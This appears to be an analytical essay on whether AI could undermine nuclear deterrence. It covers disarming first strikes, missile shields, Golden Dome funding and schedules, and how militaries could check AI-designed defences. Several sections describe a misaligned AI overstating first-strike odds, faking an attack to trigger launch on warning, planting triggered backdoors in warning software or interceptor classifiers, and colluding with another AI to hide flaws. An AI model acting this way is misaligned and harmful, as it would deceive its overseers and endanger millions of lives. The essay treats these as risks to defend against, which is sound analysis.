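Bombers and underwater drones are slow, and crews can recall bombers after take-off. They are poor weapons for a surprise attack but good for retaliation. A country that trusted them to get through would have less need to launch its missiles on warning, so a false alarm would be less dangerous.

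### A shield helps whoever strikes first

Missile defence is most useful to a country that has already attacked. A full Russian attack would overwhelm any defence the United States could build soon, but if an American counterforce strike first destroyed 95 per cent of Russia's 1,550 deployed warheads, only about 80 would remain. Assigning eight interceptors to each would take 640, which would cost about $45 billion at the price of America's present interceptors. With a 55 per cent hit rate and independent misses, they would have an 87 per cent chance of stopping all 80.

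As *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out, a defence doesn't have to stop a full attack by itself if it only has to intercept the missiles that a first strike missed. A government may sincerely want the defence for protection, but its rival can't tell that from the hardware. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to make itself safer make another less safe, and the other responds.

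The shield would only be useful in this way if the first strike found nearly everything, including the submarines and mobile launchers.

### Could AI find the submarines?

Seawater blocks radar and most other radiation, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. This is difficult because the ocean is large, noisy and getting noisier, and modern submarines are so quiet that some have collided underwater without noticing each other.

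AI could help find submarines by combining many weak signals. These might come from underwater microphones, instruments that detect the slight magnetic disturbance of a steel hull, and satellites with synthetic aperture radar, which can sometimes detect the faint wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Pimpale thinks satellites with lasers could also detect submarines, even stationary ones, down to about 200 metres in clear weather. AI-piloted underwater drones would then follow the submarines the satellites had found.

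From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, which were loud and had to pass through a gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain that the Americans had lined with microphones. But in 2018 a retired naval intelligence officer said the United States couldn't count on finding China's submarines in a crisis, even though they are noisier than Russia's.

To destroy a country's missile submarines, an attacker would have to track all of them at the same time, almost continuously. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a one-megaton depth charge destroys a modern missile submarine within 2.25 miles. A submarine moving at 10 miles an hour leaves that circle in under 14 minutes. After an hour it could be anywhere in an area 20 times as large, and the attacker would need at least 20 such weapons to be sure of sinking it. If ten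 submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each, the chance of sinking all ten is about 60 per cent, and a single survivor might carry as many as 200 warheads.

The submarines' owners can also make the search harder by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia and China keep their missile submarines close to home, where their own drones and microphones can help protect them. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

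### Could AI find the mobile launchers?

Mobile launchers seem easier to find. Winter-Levy calls finding them a proven use of AI, and China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, which provides plenty of examples for training the software. Moving launchers at night or under cloud can hide them from cameras, but it wouldn't hide them from a dense network of radar satellites, because radar works in both conditions.

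The remaining ways to hide a launcher are cheap and don't require good AI. Lalwani suggests hanging netting over roads and building dummy launchers, and crews can use tunnels and drive faster. In a crisis, a country could also shoot down some of the satellites and move its launchers through the resulting gaps in coverage, though that would be very provocative.

In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons at known locations, so an attacker that strikes without warning may not have to find moving launchers.

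### Pimpale's case for a disarming strike

Pimpale's analysis is a useful test, because the AI in it is close to a weak AGI. He assumes that in 2032 to 2038 AI does most programming and nearly all routine office work, but isn't necessarily superintelligent. Either the United States or China has a significant lead, and the leader puts its AI to work in its defence industry. It builds three things:

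- A satellite network and underwater drones that find submarines, which he thinks could become practical within two to four years.
- Missiles so accurate that very small warheads can destroy silos. He thinks this might cut the death toll in the target country from millions to tens of thousands, which would make a first strike easier for politicians to contemplate.
- Thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit, to stop whatever survives.

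The attack comes in peacetime, when most of the target's weapons are in known places. Submarines near the coast fire missiles that follow low, fast paths and arrive in under ten minutes, while jamming and cyberattacks slow the response. Pimpale estimates that a country could become capable of such an attack two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead.

Pimpale's figure of 100,000 interceptors makes sense only as part of a plan to attack first. The CBO's design needs 780 satellites to engage each missile in a simultaneous launch, so 100,000 could engage about 128. That is too few for a full Russian attack but might be plenty for the few missiles left after a successful first strike. At the CBO's price of $22 million each, with a life of five years, replacing the interceptors would cost $440 billion a year. If AI made them ten times cheaper, the bill would be $44 billion, which a superpower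 could afford.

The schedule is harder to believe. To put up 100,000 satellites in five years, a country would have to launch 20,000 a year, while SpaceX has taken about seven years to build its network of just over 10,000. A seven-month lead would run out long before the shield was finished, and by then the rival's AI would be as good as the AI that designed the shield. Pimpale concedes that research eventually has to wait for experiments, that much manufacturing knowledge isn't written down, and that one leak during the months of preparation could send the target's submarines to sea. He also says that his analysis is qualitative because much of the relevant information is secret. The estimate of two to five years is best read as an informed guess about a country with a very large lead.

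### Would a government dare?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI could improve every part of a first strike, but they doubt that it could make a leader confident enough to order one. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* summarises their view that even 5 per cent of an arsenal could do unacceptable damage and that nobody can rehearse the attack. They also point out that the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for a few years after 1945 and didn't use it to disarm the Soviet Union.

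Pimpale would answer that the shield would deal with the 5 per cent, but no one can test the shield against a real retaliation either. The president would have to trust the submarine tracking, the missiles and the interceptors all at once, on their first day of use. If each had a 90 per cent chance of working well enough, the chance that all three did would be about 73 per cent, which is too low for any sane president to start a nuclear war.

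Some strategists favour damage limitation, the view that the ability to destroy most of an enemy's arsenal is worth having even if some weapons would survive, because losing two cities is far better than losing 20. Winter-Levy says this has long been American policy, though most academics are sceptical of it. A government that holds this view might strike first if it became convinced that war was coming anyway.

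Weisiger (2025) gives a more general reason for scepticism in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*. Each side in a war makes itself unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would often lose. Germany's attack on France in 1940 was clever, but it would have ended badly if the Allies had understood the plan sooner. An AGI might find the best available plan, but that plan would still be a gamble. Weisiger concludes that a rational government would almost never attempt a disarming strike while nuclear weapons remain easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop. This seems right, but it doesn't refute Pimpale, who is arguing about whether AI will change those two conditions.

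Goldstein and Salib are less sure either way. They point out that nuclear weapons are simple, old and not connected to networks, and that AI can't change how sound travels through churning water. They also object to assuming that AI can do anything, however difficult.

A weak AGI probably couldn't make a government confident enough to try to disarm Russia or China, unless the government had a lead of several years and the rival failed to react. A smaller nuclear power with few submarines would be much more vulnerable.

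All of these arguments assume that the attacker fears retaliation, which an AI might not. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* pointed out that an AI could restore itself from backups and might accept losing 99 per cent of its own side if the enemy lost everything. A weak AGI could hardly count on enough infrastructure surviving to restore it. Still, a misaligned AI advising a government on a first strike could have a much lower standard for success than that government, and a reason to overstate the odds.

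### The ABM Treaty and its end

The United States and the Soviet Union considered missile defences dangerous enough to ban most of them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 banned space-based interceptors and allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each. A protocol in 1974 reduced this to one site. Each government reasoned that if neither country could shield its people, neither could hope to win by striking first, and neither would need to keep adding missiles to get through the other's defences. The Soviet Union had already begun to build a defence around Moscow, and the United States had started putting several warheads on each missile partly to overwhelm it.

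The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, saying it needed protection from countries such as North Korea. The next day Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented Poseidon and several other new weapons as answers to American missile defence. China has built hundreds of new silos and is moving towards launch on warning. Pimpale reports that fear of an American first strike allegedly contributed to that move. *One Step Back, Two Steps Forward*, which includes China's reaction to American defences among its case studies, attributes arms build-ups and distrust to such defences.

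This history suggests, but doesn't prove, that missile defence caused the build-ups. Both governments had other reasons to want new weapons, including America's accurate conventional missiles, and both gain from blaming Washington. But they seem to have been planning for what the system might become, since they reacted so strongly even though it had only 44 interceptors and could stop a handful of missiles at most.

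*Missile Defense and the Offense-Defense Relationship* argues that missile defence destabilises relations between the major powers even though it still doesn't work against them. Difficulty and expense have limited missile defence since 2002, and the article proposes replacing those limits with agreed ones. If AI made interceptors cheap and reliable, the present limits would weaken or disappear, which would strengthen the case for agreed ones.

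### Launch on warning is the cheap response

A missile shield could make a false alarm more dangerous. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and wants to be sure of landing 30 on anyone who attacks it. It expects 10 per cent of its warheads to survive a first strike, which is exactly enough. If its rival then builds a shield that stops 90 per cent of incoming warheads, only 3 of those 30 would land.

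The country can get 30 warheads through the shield again by building another 2,700, or by preparing to launch all 300 before the first strike lands. Building the extra warheads would take many years and a great deal of money. If the country already has early warning, launching sooner takes little more than a change of policy.

Launch on warning is also the policy that an AI would exploit by faking an attack. A shield meant to protect one country could therefore make its rival easier to trick into starting a nuclear war, and the rival's early warning may be much worse than that of the shielded country.

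Goldstein and Salib say a frightened state might also give more officers the authority to launch, in case a drone killed the president, but an AI could then try to deceive any of those officers. Or the state could build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps sending it a coded message. An AI could set off that system just by blocking the message, without having to fake nuclear explosions.

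Pimpale expects governments to enlarge their arsenals, shorten their decision times and target one another's satellites and AI industries as soon as they believe that AI might undermine their deterrents, even if no working shield exists. Some advances would be invisible. A country could become much better at finding submarines by using AI to analyse its existing sonar recordings, without building anything, and its rival might assume that it had made this advance. Weisiger agrees that a belief that AI threatens deterrents could be destabilising, but he thinks it would be mistaken and that leaders who understand the limits of AI needn't act on it.

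### Does AI-built defence make nuclear war less likely?

In principle, the world is safest when defence clearly beats attack. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they arm heavily and their wars are large. When attack has a strong advantage, wars are more likely but shorter and smaller.

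The last result doesn't fit nuclear war, which could be both short and enormous. But the model shows that a change that ends well can make things worse on the way. For years, a country building a national shield would be unable to stop a full attack but might be able to stop the weakened retaliation that follows its own first strike. During those years, the shield most tempts its owner to strike first and most alarms other countries. That period may never end if rivals add warheads, decoys and underwater drones as fast as the shield improves.

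A shield can raise the risk of war and still be worth having, because it also reduces the damage a war would do. If it stops 80 per cent of the warheads and nothing else changes, fewer arrive on average unless war becomes at least five times as likely. But if the rival responds by tripling its arsenal, 60 per cent of the original number get through, and war only has to become about 1.7 times as likely to cancel the benefit. Even a small shield does the most good against an accident, such as the launch of a single missile by mistake.

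AI-designed defence seems most likely to lower the risk when it protects weapons and warning systems instead of whole countries. *One Step Back, Two Steps Forward* proposes limited point defences, which are interceptors that guard a particular target. Interceptors around a missile field make retaliation more certain and give the field's owner less reason to launch quickly. They also cost less than defending cities, because only some of the silos have to survive, whereas a city defence fails if a few warheads get through. Better early warning doesn't threaten anyone's ability to retaliate, and it helps most when both sides have it.

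A national missile shield held by only one side would probably raise the risk of nuclear war while the rival could still respond, and AI could make that period more dangerous by speeding up both the shield's construction and the rival's fear of it. Shields might eventually lower the risk if both sides had them, a treaty limited the weapons they had to stop, and nobody had a good way around them. Without those conditions, an aligned AI that designed an excellent missile defence for one government could leave a misaligned AI with an easier target in another country.

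## Would militaries adopt defences designed by AI?

Militaries would probably adopt AI-designed warning software first, sensors later and interceptors last. The barriers to adoption are money, the time needed to field a design, trust in the design, and law or policy. Software is cheap but hard to trust. Interceptors are expensive and would take a long time to build even if everyone trusted the design. Law and policy block very little.

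Militaries would probably adopt AI designs gradually rather than through a single decision. Engineers at defence contractors already use AI to write code and run simulations, and AI can take on more of this work without anyone at the defence ministry approving the change. This makes adoption easier, but AI-made parts could also enter a warning system before anyone has worked out how to check them.

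### Money

Golden Dome shows how a missile defence can run short of money even when the president wants it. Congress gave the programme nearly $25 billion in 2025 through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the Pentagon asked for another $17.1 billion through reconciliation and only $398 million through the ordinary budget, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). About 98 per cent of the request depended on a bill that Republicans would have to pass with almost no Democratic votes.

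Congress hasn't passed the reconciliation bill that would fund Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system. Colorado Politics' *General charged with Golden Dome raises alarm over future funding* (2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, left Golden Dome out of a smaller package he presented in July. The Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. *Key Pentagon priorities in peril after Democratic sweep* (Demarest and Novelly, 2026) describes another reconciliation bill as a long shot before the new Congress sits and impossible afterwards.

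A stopgap budget, which keeps the government running until 11 December, doesn't solve the problem. Programmes normally keep spending at roughly their previous rate under a stopgap, but General Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in August that his programme had almost nothing in the ordinary budget from which to calculate a rate. Defense Daily's *Without Reconciliation, ‘There Is No Golden Dome Because There Is No Funding’* (2026) quotes his warning that the programme would stop at whatever it had already built. His deputy, Marcia Holmes, said in November that she wasn't concerned, because the programme had already committed all its money to contracts. They could both be right, since those contracts pay for the current work but not for the next stage.

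Congress seems to object more to the bill and the way the Pentagon presented it than to missile defence itself. The Senate's defence appropriators, who write the spending bill, proposed adding $9.4 billion to the ordinary budget, which would give Golden Dome a little over half of what the Pentagon asked for. They also want an independent cost estimate. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump’s $1.5 trillion defense budget to be blocked by democrats* cites a person familiar with the planning as saying Democrats still want to fund modernisation the Pentagon genuinely needs. Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, told Colorado Politics that Golden Dome might need a new name to outlast President Trump and might have to drop some or all of its orbital interceptors.

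Sensors are safer from cuts because other parts of the military also want them. Guetlein said the Space Force was already investing in several of the space systems that Golden Dome pays for, and could keep investing in them without the programme.

Orbital interceptors have no such fallback, and the Pentagon's early plans for buying them were small. JNS's *US Space Force awards Golden Dome prototype contracts*, citing Reuters, puts the eventual production contracts at $1.8 billion to $3.4 billion a year. At the CBO's average price of $22 million, the higher figure would buy about 155 satellites a year. Each lasts about five years, so the United States could keep roughly 770 in orbit, slightly fewer than the 780 the CBO's design needs to engage a single missile. If AI made the satellites ten times cheaper, the same money could buy enough to engage about ten missiles launched together.

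Money is much less of a problem for warning software. An AI can write a patch for almost nothing, and testing it costs a tiny fraction of a defence budget.

### Fielding time

Fielding times vary so much that an average would be misleading. Some dates in this table are plans, and the interceptor dates in particular may slip.

| American system | Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-based interceptors (GMD) | Order to deploy, December 2002 | First interceptor in its silo, July 2004 | About 1½ years |
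| Small demonstration satellites for tracking missiles | Order, October 2020 | First launch, April 2023 | 2½ years |
| SBIRS infrared warning satellites | Main contract, 1996 | First launch to geostationary orbit, 2011 | About 15 years |
| Golden Dome | President's order, January 2025 | First capability due in summer 2028, completion in 2035 | 3½ years, then 10 |
| Orbital interceptors | First prototype agreements, late 2025 | First purchases due in 2030 | 4 to 5 years before production |
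| Columbia-class missile submarine | Start of construction, 2020 | First boat due in service in 2031 | 11 years |
| B61-12 bomb, a refurbished older weapon | Start of engineering, 2012 | First bomb in 2021, last in 2024 | 9 to 12 years |

The orbital interceptors have the most detailed public schedule. The Space Force made 20 agreements with 12 companies in late 2025 and early 2026 and announced them in April 2026. They are worth up to $3.2 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Space Force Awards $3.2 Billion To 12 Companies For Space-Based Interceptor Work*, so that figure is a ceiling. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sets funds and dates for secret Golden Dome space programme*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, gives these stages:

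1. A ground test by the end of 2026.
2. Flight tests in space in 2027 and 2028.
3. An attempt to shoot down a test target in 2029.
4. Purchases from some of the successful companies in 2030.

Guetlein said in August that every competitor in the space-based interceptor competition looked set to advance to the second of its four gates, though he hadn't yet seen the results of the first (Defense Daily, *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test*). He has also said that Golden Dome is on schedule for 2028. But if the Pentagon doesn't buy orbital interceptors until 2030, the system it switches on in 2028 can include prototypes of them at most. NDTV Profit's *What Is Golden Dome?* (2026) mentions reports that the Pentagon's own plan expects only a demonstration under ideal conditions by the end of 2028.

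The companies are taking a considerable risk. A company that builds a midcourse interceptor can win about $60 million for the ground test and $126 million for the first flight, plus $40 million if it is the first to complete that flight. That adds up to $226 million, but industry executives told Reuters that building and testing one prototype could cost $200 million to $2 billion. There are more prizes later, but a company mainly has to hope for production orders, which Congress may never fund. AI that cut engineering costs would make this gamble more attractive.

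Software is much quicker to field. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that Golden Dome's first two large tests, in autumn 2025 and June 2026, concentrated on command software and the links that carry data from sensors to weapons. The Pentagon was therefore testing this software before any of the new orbital interceptors had flown. A government in a hurry can also prepare tests faster. Guetlein asked the Missile Defense Agency in January 2026 for a complex test that summer, and it delivered one within six months.

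How soon a military gets new sensors depends largely on what it orders. The SBIRS satellites were large, complicated and new, and took about 15 years to reach geostationary orbit. The demonstration satellites took two and a half years because they were small and their builders adapted existing designs. An AI that designed warning satellites for quick production might save more time than one that designed the best possible satellite.

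GMD entered service fastest, but only because the government deployed the interceptors before it had finished testing them. Engineers had also been working on the kill vehicle since the 1990s. The deployed version didn't hit a target in a test until September 2006, two years after the first interceptor went into its silo. The Missile Defense Agency's repeated attempts to fix the kill vehicle suggest that this haste was expensive. A frightened enough government could field an AI-designed interceptor the same way, and would learn about its faults only after deployment.

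Submarines and warheads are among the slower weapons to build, even though the United States has been building both for generations. This also limits defence, because a country that wants a more secure second strike can't get new submarines quickly.

### Why a planted flaw is worse than a fault

A defence ministry can't confirm that an AI is aligned by watching it behave well, because a misaligned AI that understood its situation could behave just as well. It could do honest engineering for years and plant a single flaw in a system it expected to matter.

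Ordinary testing finds faults that turn up by chance, but it can miss a flaw planted to take effect only after a particular signal. Suppose a program fails only when it receives one particular 64-bit number. A computer that tried a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Millions of successful tests would therefore be almost no evidence that the flaw was absent.

A sabotaged defence can leave a country worse off than no defence, because rivals react to it. Suppose a rival triples its arsenal in response to a shield that stops 80 per cent of warheads. If the shield works, 40 per cent fewer warheads get through than if it had never been built, but if a planted flaw switches it off, three times as many do. The shield therefore makes the country worse off on average if the chance of sabotage is above about 17 per cent, even assuming that it doesn't make war more likely.

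Sabotaged early warning could be worse still. If a misaligned AI has written a country's warning software, it can choose when a fake attack appears and make the records look normal afterwards. The fake attack could trick the country into launching its missiles. A country without early warning can't be tricked this way, because it can't launch on warning.

### Which designs can people check?

Small, critical programs are the easiest to check, because engineers can demand a proof that the code meets its specification. But people have to write the specification, or at least understand it, because an AI that writes both the code and the specification could leave a gap in the specification and still give a valid proof that the code meets it.

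Correct source code isn't enough either. Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, showed in 1984 that a compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) could secretly add a back door to other programs. It could also add the code that does this to new versions of itself, leaving no trace in the source code of the compiler or the programs. Engineers can guard against this by checking the compiled program against its source, as the developers of seL4 have done. This is feasible for a small core of code, but probably not yet for all the software in a national warning centre.

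Some parts of a sensor are easier to check than others. Engineers can measure an antenna or a telescope and compare the results with what physics predicts. They can also run a new satellite alongside the old ones for a year and compare the launches they report. The electronics are harder to check, because a modern chip can contain billions of transistors and a small change to a few of them may be almost impossible to find. A targeted flaw is harder to plant if the military buys standard chips from a supplier that doesn't know where they will be used.

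A military can detect a sabotaged sensor by comparing its readings with other sensors', unless the same AI designed the satellites, the radars and the processing software and made them all show the same fake attack. So it should avoid having one AI design the whole system, however good its designs are.

Engineers can thoroughly test some parts of an interceptor, such as the rocket motor, but not others. The most worrying of these is a neural network that decides which object is the warhead, because nobody can work out what such a network will do by inspecting it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that a dishonest trainer can hide a trigger in a classifier so that no feasible number of test inputs will reveal it. This doesn't mean that a weak AGI would manage such sabotage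 in a real interceptor, but it does mean that militaries couldn't rely on tests alone to rule it out.

A planted flaw would also be in every interceptor of the same design, so firing more of them at the same warhead wouldn't help. A flaw in orbital interceptors could make them fire when nobody is attacking.

### Could a second AI check the first?

Having a different AI inspect the design, or produce its own version for comparison, would give more assurance. It would catch many mistakes, but one experiment gives reason to be cautious about how much assurance it would add. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), 27 students separately wrote the same program for a simplified missile defence, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor.

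The researchers ran each version on a million test cases. The programs were good, and several never failed. But two or more versions failed on the same test case 1,255 times, far more often than if their failures had been independent. The programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult, even though they had never discussed it with each other.

Those students made honest mistakes. Two AIs trained on similar data might share more blind spots than the students did, and two misaligned AIs might recognise each other's flaws and deliberately leave them in place. A weaker AI that engineers have more reason to trust could be a better inspector, if the design is simple enough for it to understand.

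To trust a defence designed by AI, a military may have to insist on a design that its own engineers can understand, with separate parts, simple interfaces and no large neural network in any part whose failure could cause a launch. Such a design would probably perform worse than the best one the AI could produce. For early warning, that loss seems worth accepting, because avoiding false alarms depends more on independence than on the last few per cent of accuracy. For interceptors that have to find warheads among decoys, the understandable design may not be good enough.

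### Signs of eagerness

The Pentagon's recent behaviour suggests that distrust of AI won't do much to stop it from adopting AI-designed defences. In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (January 2026), Hegseth told officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. He wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he listed testing and certification among the blockers to remove. The strategy covers military AI in general, and nuclear command has stricter rules, but some of this attitude will probably reach the contractors who build warning systems.

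On 23 June 2026 Hegseth announced what he called the first milestone test of Golden Dome, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. In a social media post, which is the closest thing to an official account, he wrote that a system called Dynamic Defense Autonomous Defeat "flawlessly and autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated" several incoming threats, and that it used directed energy (lasers or microwaves). *Pentagon Demonstrates Directed Energy Weapons at White Sands* (Edwards, 2026) reports that several laser and microwave weapons took part in a demonstration there that day.

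The targets were drones and cruise missiles, which are much easier to hit with a laser than an ICBM is. Guetlein called the test a fraction of what he has to deliver by 2028. He also said it met every objective, but the Pentagon has published few details that would let an outsider judge. The test shows that the Pentagon is willing to let a machine find and shoot at incoming weapons, but not that AI designed the system or that anyone has solved the problem of checking an AI's design.

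Militaries have long let machines fire in self-defence. American warships have carried a gun that can do this since 1980. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft by mistake, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. The military's problem in that case was too much trust in software that had no hidden motives.

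The people who might slow adoption also have less power than they did. NDTV Profit reports that Hegseth has moved to limit the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose criticisms of GMD's simulations are some of the most useful public evidence about missile defence. Congress may do more to slow adoption, if only by accident. *Cancellations, investigations, and even impeachment could be ahead under Democratic Congress* (Myers, 2026) lists the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command among the projects that could collapse without funding.

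### What the pledges and laws cover

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022, but Russia had not done so by the time Biden and Xi met. An American law of December 2024 goes a little further and makes it US policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the checks that confirm an order is genuine and the principle that a person must act to carry out the president's decision.

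These pledges restrict who or what may order a launch, but they don't stop a military from using AI to design satellites, write warning software or aim interceptors. The agreement between Biden and Xi is also a political statement without inspections, and a later president could drop it. Such narrow pledges leave militaries free to try to improve early warning with AI, but also to use software that nobody has properly checked.

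Interceptors face few legal limits. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but allows conventional ones, and the ABM Treaty's ban on space-based interceptors ended in 2002. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Some defences against sudden attacks on bases and ships are exempt from the directive's extra review if an operator supervises them. An orbital interceptor that has to fire over another country within 15 seconds would be hard to fit within that exemption. Shephard Media's *Golden Dome for America hits one-year mark but key questions remain* reported in May 2026 that the Pentagon still had to settle who would have authority to operate the system and under what policies.

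### Russia and China

Russia's and China's warning systems matter as much as America's, but both governments publish far less about their plans. The available evidence suggests that money and the time needed to field new systems could be serious obstacles for Russia. Its old warning satellites had stopped working by early 2015, and it didn't launch the first replacement until that November, so for months it had to rely on ground radars. Since then, the war in Ukraine has absorbed much of its defence budget, and sanctions have made satellite electronics harder to buy.

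China has more money than Russia and less old equipment to replace, so it could probably field an AI-designed warning network faster. Its drive towards launch on warning also gives it a reason to hurry. But its experts may be more cautious about AI than outsiders assume. Sam Bresnick, in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by defence specialists, many of whom worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and whether commanders could trust AI systems. The officers who decide what to buy may think differently.

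Neither Russia nor China would accept on trust a warning system designed by an American AI. A proof could help, since their engineers could check it with their own tools without relying on American assurances. They would still worry about whatever the proof left out, and American officials would worry about teaching a rival how American software works.

An earlier attempt at cooperation needed no advanced technology. Over the New Year of 2000, when people feared that computers would mishandle the date, Russian and American officers in Colorado watched American warning data together. That June, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow for sharing data on missile launches. It never opened, partly because the two governments couldn't settle who would pay taxes and who would be liable for damage.

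## Could a misaligned AI two years behind still win against an aligned one?

If an aligned AI has a two-year lead, people have two years to design defences with its help and put them into service before a misaligned AI reaches the same ability. By then, the aligned AI will also have improved for another two years.

### What is two years worth?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, scores 135.9, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 167. This 31-point gap is nearly four times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

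METR, which tests AI agents, measures the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. If that length doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years. At METR's slower rate for 2019 to 2025, one doubling every 207 days, it grows between 11- and 12-fold. An AI two years behind that could manage one-hour tasks would therefore face a leader that could manage tasks of eight working days at the faster rate, or about one and a half working days at the slower one.

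Neither number measures military power. Being able to handle tasks 64 times as long doesn't give an AI 64 times as many interceptors or extend the range of its radars. The tests mostly cover computer tasks with clear measures of success. A war also depends on factories, secret information and who controls the equipment.

A lead also matters less when the deciding task is easy for both sides. Suppose the leader's odds of success at any task are ten times the latecomer's. If the latecomer succeeds 50 per cent of the time, the leader succeeds 91 per cent of the time, but if the latecomer succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the leader's success rate is less than one percentage point higher.

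Real models show the same pattern. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, a US government body that tests AI, compares the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with several American ones. On hard school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5 per cent. On a test of turning known flaws in browser software into attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent.

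Some steps in faking a missile attack may be easy for both AIs. Engineers could already simulate an attack in 1979, so an AI two years behind could do it too. It is more likely to fail at breaking into an isolated military network, which is much harder.

### Today's gaps are much shorter

The best-measured gaps are between closed models, which developers keep under their control, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Open models matter here because nobody can withdraw one after its release or monitor every copy. If one were misaligned, there might be no overseer able to shut it down.

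Epoch AI estimated the gap across many benchmarks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covered only cyberattacks, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate of the gap in that field.

| What the testers compared | How far the best open models were behind |
|---|---|
| Many benchmarks, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
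| Overall ability of GLM-5.2, June 2026 (CAISI) | About 6 months |
| Cyber ability of GLM-5.2, June 2026 (CAISI) | About 4 months |
| Cyber ability of GLM-5.2, June 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber ability of GLM-5.3, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

Four months is a low estimate of the open models' lag, because Epoch AI counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of recalculations from resampled data. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the gap grew to six months. Six months also fits the index better, since the average gap of 8 points is about six months of progress at a rate of 31 points in two years.

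The true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more for public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of both kinds of test, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although testers may have used hosting companies that ran the open models badly. Doubling six months gives a year, which is half of the two-year lead.

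The gap in cyber abilities may also have narrowed, since AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, but warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from it.

A misaligned AI might not be behind at all. Thieves could copy the leader's model and retrain it, or the leading developer's next model could be misaligned. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who is fairly optimistic about surviving misaligned AI, predicts uneven progress by many developers in many countries, with no convenient pause. He expects companies to have already put AI into many risky uses by the time an AI can do expert safety research by itself. Assuming a two-year lead therefore strongly favours the aligned side.

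### The case for the leader

The most general form of the leader's case is the strategy-stealing assumption, that people with aligned AI can gain as much influence as a misaligned AI with the same resources. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applies it to influence over the long-run future and requires that influence to be flexible, meaning that people can decide later how to use it.

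The name comes from game theory. In a game where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win, because the first player could make any move and then use the same strategy.

Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 per cent. Christiano borrows an argument from Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, in which people divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. By symmetry, all hundred parties should end up with equal shares, so people keep 99 per cent. This only requires people's AI to be as good as the misaligned one, and with a two-year lead it would be better.

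Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true. He lists eleven ways it could fail, but treats it as a good enough approximation to reason from. It works well for making money, since an aligned AI can copy a misaligned AI's business plan and put the profits in a different account, but badly for destruction, because an aligned AI gains nothing by copying a faked missile attack. Christiano also points out that a large majority can stop a minority's harmful plan instead of copying it. For nuclear war, the argument that the leading aligned AI would win depends on it stopping the misaligned one.

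Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment on Christiano's essay that people with aligned AI and 99 per cent of the resources would probably keep them if they didn't fight among themselves. He was less clear about how the world would reach that position. Rival nuclear powers are a serious difficulty for this argument, since they are already close to fighting one another in the situations that matter.

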